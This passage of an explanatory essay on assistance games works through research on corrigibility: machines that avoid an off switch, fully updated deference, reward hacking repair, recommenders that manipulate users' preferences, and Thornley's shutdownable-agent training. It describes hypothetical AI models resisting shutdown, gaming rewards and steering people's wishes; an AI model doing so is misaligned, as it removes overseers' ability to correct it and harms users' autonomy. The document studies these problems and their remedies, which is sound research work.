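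Adding an off switch doesn't help, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty machine is sure that carrying on is worth at least 2. When Carey made the machine obey the switch automatically, the person got 0.9 on average, but the machine took a route that avoided the switch if it could. Giving it a large reward for shutting down made even the correct version shut itself down, which was useless. Giving it the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward, but failed if avoiding it slightly increased its reward.

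The mistake in these games is a reversed sign, but Carey says that a wrong prior produces the same failures with only trivial changes, and that a bad discount rate can cause related ones. In the earlier case where Ana decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the assistant asks her about a lease only if it thinks the chance of a hidden drawback is above about 2.6 per cent. If it starts out believing the chance is 0.1 per cent when it is really 40 per cent, it signs the lease and loses 2 points on average, whereas asking would have gained 5.3.

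Carey argued that people need an off switch for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers getting the prior and the reward function right. He wanted a small, separately checked part of the program to handle shutdown, and thought designers could probably build one within an assistance game. It is harder to ensure that the rest of the machine has no reason to remove or work around it.

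*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together are enough for a machine in an assistance game to accept shutdown when it should. The machine can infer the relevant hidden facts from its observations, it knows what the person has observed, it can shut itself down, and the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. A machine with a badly wrong prior is unlikely to meet the first condition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results about machines resisting shutdown. Its no-go result for simple maximisers of expected reward covers cases where shutdown yields zero reward forever but some states that people consider catastrophic yield a positive reward.

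### When the assistant has finished learning

Even without a programming error, a machine may have less reason to accept correction the more it learns. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and reports an exchange about it between Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky.

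An assistant that could check a flat itself already had a possible reason to ignore Ana's order to stop. If she makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, asking her about the first lease is worth 4.6 points. If investigating uses up 1 point and the assistant expects it to settle the matter, the assistant values investigating at 6 − 1 = 5 points and prefers it to asking.

The plan depends on the assistant knowing what to look for. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that Ana wants quiet evenings at home or musical ones. It can find out which, plan her month accordingly, and treat her complaints about never seeing her friends as mistakes, because they don't bear on the one question it was uncertain about. Yudkowsky added that a machine can stop deferring before it is certain, as soon as it expects that no further evidence will be worth collecting. If it can foresee that point,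 it already has a reason to protect itself from being switched off.

Russell replied that MIRI's example works only because the machine starts by giving zero probability to everything people really want. A machine with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior excluded the true utility function but included one 0.1 per cent different, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would probably still do far better than without help.

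Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values, and that a machine using it wouldn't let anyone edit the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two seem to disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

Russell's 0.1 per cent measures the loss in the final result, which designers can't usually predict from the objective. In Ana's monthly plan, an objective that includes only one of the two things she values can lead to unlimited loss. But Yudkowsky only asserts in this exchange that every known rule would end up far from human values, and Russell is right that a machine that has learned Ana's objectives well needs less correction. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty can't be the only safeguard against a bad prior, because a bad prior can also remove the uncertainty.

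### How far a wider prior helps

Russell's reply does work well in the monthly plan. Suppose the assistant is sure that Ana values time at home, and gives some probability to her valuing time with friends equally. If that probability is p, the assistant maximises ln x + p ln y. When friends do matter to her, she gets these results:

| Probability that friends matter | Hours at home and with friends | Ana's utility |
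|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52.6 and 47.4 | 7.82 |
| 50% | 66.7 and 33.3 | 7.71 |
| 10% | 90.9 and 9.1 | 6.72 |
| 1% | 99.0 and 1.0 | 4.59 |
| 0% | Approaching 100 and 0 | No lower limit |

The right answer gives 7.82, so the assistant can be very wrong about how much friends matter and still do well. Giving even a 10 per cent probability to friends mattering avoids most of the damage. The same figures apply if the assistant is certain that friends matter but gives them the wrong weight. A designer who isn't sure how much Ana cares about something should therefore include it with a rough weight instead of leaving it out.

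This protection works only for things that someone thought to include. Carey objected that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values takes far too much computing. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain mistakes. Further learning can also undo the protection. If the assistant has the wrong model of how Ana chooses, it might lower a sensible probability of 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent after watching her for a year.

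### Stopping early and asking again

Designers can also limit how much the assistant can change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that several earlier works proposed limiting a machine's optimization power when its objective may be wrong. If Ana starts with an even split and the assistant can move only ten hours, she ends up with 60 hours at home and 40 with friends, and her utility falls by just 0.04. But the best limit depends on where she starts. If she starts with 20 hours at home and 80 with friends, she benefits most when the assistant can move exactly 30 hours. To know that, a designer would need to know what the objective left out.

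Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Such a robot can't do harm by neglect, but it may be unable to do anything at all. Ana's 100 hours are all in use, so her assistant couldn't add an hour at home without taking one from her time with friends. They also thought it would be hard to make a machine preserve many unlisted attributes.

Their other remedy was to let the person change the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy much of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. They got a better result by assuming that the robot doesn't waste resources. At each interval the person gives it the attributes she is currently most sensitive to, meaning those where a unit of resources makes the most difference to her. For Ana,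 the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. With 20 hours at home and 80 with friends, they are 0.05 and 0.0125, so more time at home is the right objective for now.

Ana can stop the assistant at an even split if she reviews the plan after every ten hours it moves. If it moves 70 hours before she looks, the split is already 90 and 10, which gives her less utility than she started with. The guarantee therefore requires the assistant to change things slowly relative to how quickly she can respond. It also assumes that she can see what has changed, knows which attribute matters most to her at the moment, and can still change the objective.

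### Repairing a reward function

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that partly automates this kind of correction. The method learns a term to add to a designer's flawed reward function. It trains a machine on the current version of the function, then compares the machine's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A judge chooses between paired trajectories, one from the machine and one from the reference policy. The program then updates the added term and repeats the process.

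The program changes the original reward function as little as it can. Where the judge agrees with the original function, the program pushes the correction toward zero. Where they disagree, it favors lowering the score of the rejected trajectory over raising the score of the other. It might show Ana a month with 91 hours at home and one of her ordinary months. If she chose the ordinary month, it would lower the score for extreme plans and leave the other scores unchanged.

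Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, the reward function was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that no other cars could join. In another, the reward function left out the political cost of pandemic lockdowns, and the machine kept strict rules in place even when few people were infected. The other two tasks were giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and watering tomatoes in a grid world.

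On all four tasks, the repaired reward functions led to better results than the reference policy. On every task except traffic, the method beat each rival, including one that learned a reward function from scratch, by a statistically significant margin at some stage. After the first round of judgements, no rival beat it on any task. The method also matched or beat its rivals when the reference policy was random.

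These results suggest that a few comparisons can repair a reward function without anyone specifying the whole objective. But the researchers ran each method only three times per task, and a computer program made all the judgements using the true reward function, with some noise. The program always gives a preference, but Ana may not have one. It also compared complete trajectories, which a person would find very hard to do in the insulin task, where each was 5,760 steps long. In that task, training for longer on the repaired reward function eventually made the results worse. The researchers' limits on total regret are for a version of the method with extra exploration, which they didn't use in the experiments.

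### A test that designers can run

These remedies don't show whether a particular recommendation depends on a doubtful assumption, but a designer can often find out by changing the assumptions and running the assistant again. Carey's warnings about priors and discount rates, and the work on human models, suggest varying at least the prior, the horizon and the model of human error.

Suppose Ana is considering a lease on a flat next to a building site. Noise will subtract 6 points in the first year. Later years will add 16 points if the area improves and subtract 14 if it doesn't. The assistant initially gives the area a 60 per cent chance of improving, counts later years in full, and assumes Ana makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. It can sign the lease, drop the flat (worth 0 points) or ask her.

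| Assumptions | Value of signing | Value of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 | 4.6 | Ask |
| Chance of improvement is 50% | −5.0 | 3.5 | Ask |
| Later years count for 60% as much | −3.6 | 1.4 | Ask |
| Ana is wrong 25% of the time | −2.0 | 2.5 | Ask |
| All three changes | −5.4 | −0.45 | Drop the flat |

No single change alters the recommendation, but together the changes reverse it, so a designer who tested the assumptions one at a time would have been too confident in it. Signing is bad in every row, so the assistant can safely rule it out. To decide between asking and dropping the flat, the designer needs better evidence about at least one of the three assumptions.

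The designer must also decide how far to vary them. No recommendation holds under every possible change, since reversing the sign of every reward would reverse any preference between flats. Hong and colleagues also showed that some tiny change to the human model can ruin the inference. A more reasonable test uses mistakes that people are known to make, such as giving too little weight to later years, and ranges that fit Ana's past decisions.

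A recommendation can pass this test and still be wrong because the model leaves something out. The assistant that counted only Ana's hours at home would recommend more of them under every horizon, every model of her mistakes, and every prior about which kind of evening at home she prefers. To catch this, the designer can add a term for something the model ignores and give it a modest probability of mattering. Including a 10 per cent chance that Ana values time with friends raises the time planned with them from almost none to about nine hours a month, so the designer should ask her about her friends before the assistant plans anything.

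## What happens when the ranking is treated as fixed and complete?

The tests on the lease changed the numbers in Ana's ranking, but assumed that nothing the assistant does will alter the ranking and that it has no gaps. If either assumption is false, the assistant may have a reason to change what Ana wants or to settle questions she has left open, which could be worse than misjudging a flat.

### When a machine can change what people want

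In most assistance games, θ stays the same throughout. Even the learning guarantee that allowed Ana's preferences to change required those changes to be fixed before play began.

Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ is a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that action a will take the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The same event can therefore get different scores under her current reward function and one she may have later.

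In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over one or two steps, it does best by doing nothing. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

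The system could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. This protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will turn him back into one if he ever changes his mind. This approach can also make someone miserable, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new preferences.

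Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is worse still, because it rewards manipulation even over a single step. The system scores 100 if it changes Bob's preferences and only 10 if it leaves them alone.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one lets the machine act only in ways that every version of the person the machine could bring about would rate at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, the only option left is to do nothing.

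Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't reliably help. One theorem covers cases with two reward functions, where one action switches the person permanently from the first to the second. If the machine can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it could ever earn before it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. But a machine that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it doesn't foresee that the user will lose trust in it.

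The numbers alone also don't determine which version of a person should count. Carroll and colleagues gave Bob's numbers to another character, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but after exercising she will be glad of it and want more. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would let the trainer nudge Diana.

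These small, invented cases prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when those preferences change.

### Steering people towards easy requests

An assistant can have a similar motive even if it knows exactly what Ana wants each time she asks for something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a general-purpose assistant whose reward R(s, c) depends on the state s and on the context c, such as the user's current instruction. This looks like a good way to make it serve whatever she asks for. But if the assistant maximises the total

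R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

it also has a reason to prefer some instructions to others.

Suppose Ana's standing request is for a quiet flat near her office. Few listings fit, so the assistant earns 5 points a round. If she asked for any flat within her budget, it would earn 9. Persuading her to change the request carries a one-time deduction of 3 points. Over a single round, the assistant gets 9 − 3 = 6 by persuading her and 5 by leaving her alone, a gain of 1. Over ten rounds, it gets 90 − 3 = 87 instead of 50, a gain of 37.

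Over n rounds, the gain is 4n − 3. Deducting more points for persuasion only delays the problem. With a deduction of 30 points, steering would still produce a net gain from the eighth round on.

Both scores can be accurate. Ana may be 9 points satisfied with a flat within her budget, once that is all she is asking for. The problem is adding scores she gives in different contexts, as though 9 points on an easy request were better for her than 5 on a hard one.

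### Could the full ranking forbid it?

A defender of the whole-future ranking can reasonably reply that Russell's definition covers complete futures, which include how Ana came to make her requests. If she would hate being manipulated, futures in which the assistant manipulates her are low in her ranking, however satisfied she is in them. The mistake is in the truncated reward, which counts satisfied requests but leaves out how she came to make them.

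Carroll and colleagues prove that a fixed objective can reproduce any rule for scoring a complete trajectory, including the changes in the person's preferences along the way. A modeller can store the whole history in the state, give zero reward at every step before the last, and then award the trajectory's score. This produces an ordinary model with one unchanging reward function that recommends exactly the same behaviour as the original rule, so changing preferences don't refute the definition.

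But the theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the scoring rule. The assistant would have to learn the part of Ana's ranking that deals with its own influence on her. Suppose it assigns probability q to her putting a 100-point penalty on any future in which it talked her out of her request. Over ten rounds, steering her gains 37 points, so the assistant refrains only if it is at least 37 per cent sure that she minds. Over 26 rounds, the gain is 101 points, and it steers her even if it is certain that she minds. To prevent this, the penalty has to grow with the length of the relationship, and the assistant has to learn that too.

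The assistant would struggle to learn this by watching her. After it has persuaded her, she makes easy requests and seems content with the results, just as she would if she had changed her mind on her own. An assistant can change the behaviour its model was fitted to, which was the concern raised earlier with the Lucas critique. Here it can also change the preferences it is supposed to be learning.

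Ana may not have a settled view for the assistant to find, either. She would probably object if it hid the quiet flats from her, but not if it truthfully told her that only three had come up all year. If it mentioned those three flats every morning until she gave up, she might not know what to think, and her opinion might depend on whether she had already given up. Appealing to the preferences she would have on reflection does not solve this problem if the assistant also influences what she reflects on.

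Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have one "true reward function" covering all the versions of themselves. They also doubt that researchers could find it if it existed, since that would require either a perfect model of human bias or a person in an ideal state of mind. Their own model doesn't let a person directly express an attitude to having her preferences changed, because its reward functions score only events in the world. They suggest that reward functions could also score changes from one reward function to another. Ana could then say that she would welcome becoming fonder of cycling but not becoming less fussy about noise.

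### Filling the gaps

Fixing a ranking too early can change how Ana's preferences develop. Completing it can give the assistant preferences that she never had.

Suppose Ana can't say whether she would rather stay at her firm or retrain as a teacher. The assistant's software needs a number for each option, so its designer enters 60 for staying and 55 for retraining. Left alone, Ana is equally likely to do either. By choosing which articles and job adverts she sees, the assistant can raise the chance that she stays to 90 per cent. This raises its expected score by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, so it will do this whenever the loss in other things she values is below 2 points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about systems like this, which push people into particular careers because their programs rate those careers best.

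Giving both options 60 doesn't solve the problem. If her firm offers a small pay rise worth 1 point, staying scores 61 and the assistant again has a reason to steer her. But Ana may still be unable to compare teaching with staying, with or without the rise, even though she prefers staying with the rise to staying without it. Single numbers can't represent this, because teaching would have to score both 60 and 61.

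A tie therefore calls for different treatment from a gap, where the ranking doesn't compare the two options. Any improvement to one of two tied options should decide the choice, but if there is a gap, a small improvement may leave the choice as open as it was.

### Preferences only between futures of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using gaps in a machine's preference ranking to stop it from resisting shutdown. Earlier theorems had shown that machines with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when they are shut down. If such a machine is exactly indifferent between running for a short time and running for a long time, making either option slightly better gives it a reason to choose that option.

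Thornley would train machines to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length means the number of steps before shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so a machine prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. No improvement to a long trajectory, however large, would make the machine prefer it to a short one.

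His example is a machine that has gone wrong and cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Chance of a long run | Paperclips in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 |

Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average. Resisting yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a machine that maximised the average would resist. Thornley's machine compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in short runs (1 rather than 0) and in long runs (3 rather than 2), so Thornley's machine allows shutdown.

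The proof also assumes that a machine with no preference among several outcomes won't give up anything to change their probabilities. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose her ice cream, for example, wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Another assumption is that resisting shutdown always means giving something up. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more. The paperclip machine meets this condition because resisting uses up a paperclip's worth of effort, but the proof doesn't cover cases where the machine can resist without giving anything up.

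Thornley argues that a machine that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown at random, because in the real world it never chooses between definite lengths. A competent machine will give every length some probability whatever it does, so its choices are between gambles like those in the table, and it has a definite preference between those.

Another objection is that someone could exploit the gaps in a machine's preferences. Suppose the machine swaps the canal flat at a £50 discount for the tram flat, then swaps the tram flat for the canal flat at full price. It had no preference against either swap, but it has lost £50. Thornley answers that the machine can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect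 a choice in this way. Thornley thinks their objection hardly matters to an engineer if machines can be trained to choose this way.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried the training on simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. In their main example, a run lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The most valuable coin the agent could collect was worth 2 in a four-move run and 3 in an eight-move run.

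They grouped the runs into series of 64 and multiplied the reward in each run by

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where N is how often the agent had already chosen that length in the series, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of lengths available. If an agent chose the long run twice, its reward in the third run would be multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. The agent couldn't tell which run it was in or remember what it had chosen, so it couldn't simply alternate. The best it could do was to choose the length at random, with equal chances, and then collect as much as possible in the time available. To stop the 3-point coin from tipping the balance, they also divided each coin's value by the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length.

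They trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, roughly the score of an agent that chooses the long run 97 per cent of the time. The other ten averaged 0.9945. These ten learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents and collected 90.0 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 93.6 per cent for the ordinary agents.

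In a separate test, the researchers left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. For values from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11. So designers may not need to balance the rewards exactly.

This shows that the training works for agents whose whole policy fits in a table, but it doesn't test whether an advanced machine would let people switch it off. The agents faced definite lengths, and extending the result to real-world gambles depends on the argument about the ice-cream wheel, which Thornley and colleagues call somewhat speculative.

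Thornley's proposal puts gaps in the machine's preferences that Ana's preferences don't have. She would much rather have an assistant that runs until it finds her a flat than one that stops after a day. The proposal therefore gives up the shared payoff of an assistance game, but the machine's willingness to be switched off no longer depends on what it believes about her. Thornley and colleagues object that machines which defer out of uncertainty must already have the goal of serving the user, and that giving them this goal seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

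### When forced choices look like mistakes

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* examines gaps in the person's preferences. People who compare a language model's answers to help train it usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. The paper argues that someone in this position may choose at random and make the opposite choice the next time. She will then look irrational to a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking.

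As in the off-switch game, machines have less reason to defer to people who make mistakes. In the paper's 1,000 simulations of error-prone people, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while machines that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

Suppose the assistant asks Ana to compare many pairs of options, twice each. She can't compare 60 per cent of the pairs, so she picks at random, and her two answers on those pairs disagree half the time. On the rest, she has a clear preference but gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, so her answers disagree 9.5 per cent of the time. Overall, her answers disagree about 34 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumed a complete ranking and a constant error rate would conclude that she gives the wrong answer about 22 per cent of the time, since that rate produces the same amount of disagreement.

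For the lease with a 90 per cent chance of being good, an assistant that assumes a 22 per cent error rate values asking her at about 6.6 points and signing at 7, so it signs without asking. But if she has a clear view about the lease, asking is actually worth 8.45 points. The assistant has mistaken gaps in her preferences for poor judgement and taken away a decision she would have made well.

The paper remedies this by giving the person several utility functions. She rejects an option only if another beats it on all of them, and otherwise she may keep both. In the paper's example, one option scores 9.1 and 8.88 on two functions and another scores 9.47 and 3.05, so she keeps both. A learning program recovered two functions from 100 such choices that explained them.

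The paper distinguishes this from another reason for saying "I can't choose": the two options are too close for the person to tell apart. Boutilier and colleagues had suggested reading "I don't know" this way. A designer could often find out which reason applies by improving one of the options. If Ana can choose once £50 is taken off one flat's rent, the flats were probably close. If she is still torn, she probably can't compare them.

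For shutdown, the paper instead gives an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task, so that no amount of success elsewhere can make up for ignoring it. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's third condition, about gambles between better and worse options. It could also make an assistant timid. If almost everything it does slightly changes the chance that it will fail to obey a shutdown order, it will base almost every choice on that chance and consider finding Ana a good flat only to break ties.

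### Three weaker assumptions

A designer who doesn't want to assume a fixed, complete ranking of futures can assume less:

| Assumption | What it explains | What it leaves undecided | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking within each context | How people can choose a flat or plan a trip without ranking their lives | How to trade one context against another | The assistant has no reason to suggest a better request |
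| A set of utility functions | Why someone can stay torn after one option improves | Which of the remaining options to take | More to learn, and sometimes no action at all |
| Norms for an assistant's role | Why an assistant should inform people and not manipulate them | What counts as manipulation | People have to agree on the norms and test for them |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a single score is often reasonable within a narrow context, such as when people buying groceries weigh quality against cost. To remove the assistant's motive for steering, they suggest that it should compare two trajectories only if the same contexts occur in them at the same times. This builds on Thornley's work, and his argument that an agent won't steer when doing so lowers its score in every case also applies here. If Ana is going to change her request anyway, the assistant gets 90 points by leaving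 her alone and 87 by persuading her. If she isn't, it gets 50 or 47. Persuading her loses 3 points in both cases, so the assistant doesn't try.

But the assistant would be equally indifferent if the change were good for her. Suppose Ana keeps asking for flats near an office that is about to close. An assistant with no preference between contexts has no reason of its own to tell her to ask for something else. It also can't say whether her savings should go towards a deposit or her father's care, since those belong to different contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how to build such preferences into a machine at scale.

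Sets of utility functions do allow comparisons across a whole life, but they need a rule for choosing when the functions disagree. Suppose one function for Ana puts quiet first and another puts the journey first:

| | Quiet first | Journey first |
|---|---|---|
| Canal flat | 9 | 3 |
| Tram flat | 4 | 8 |
| Her present flat | 5 | 5 |
| A fourth flat | 3 | 2 |

Every rule drops the fourth flat. A rule that rejects an option only when another beats it on both functions keeps the other three. A rule that keeps only the options that are best on at least one function also drops Ana's present flat, so she has to move. The cautious rule from Bob's case lets the assistant act only when both functions rate the result at least as highly as staying put. It rules out both new flats, so Ana would stay where she is even if she would be happier in either one. For a choice of flat, the assistant can show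 her the remaining flats, and it needs one of these rules only when it has to act without her.

The third approach aims for good assistance, which requires the assistant to learn about Ana's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants and accepts that some choices are hard. When Ana faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about the answer. It also leaves her values room to change without manipulating them, and takes account of other people. They point out that companies already do something like this, because the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether they were helpful, truthful or harmless, not what they would like for themselves.

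This is the only one of the three that deals directly with manipulation. An assistant that follows such norms wouldn't wear Ana down over the quiet flats even if she had no view on being worn down. But the norms are vague in hard cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order a burger. "Respect her wishes" supports both instructions. A norm could give the earlier instruction priority indefinitely or for only a day, but somebody has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should make such choices collectively.
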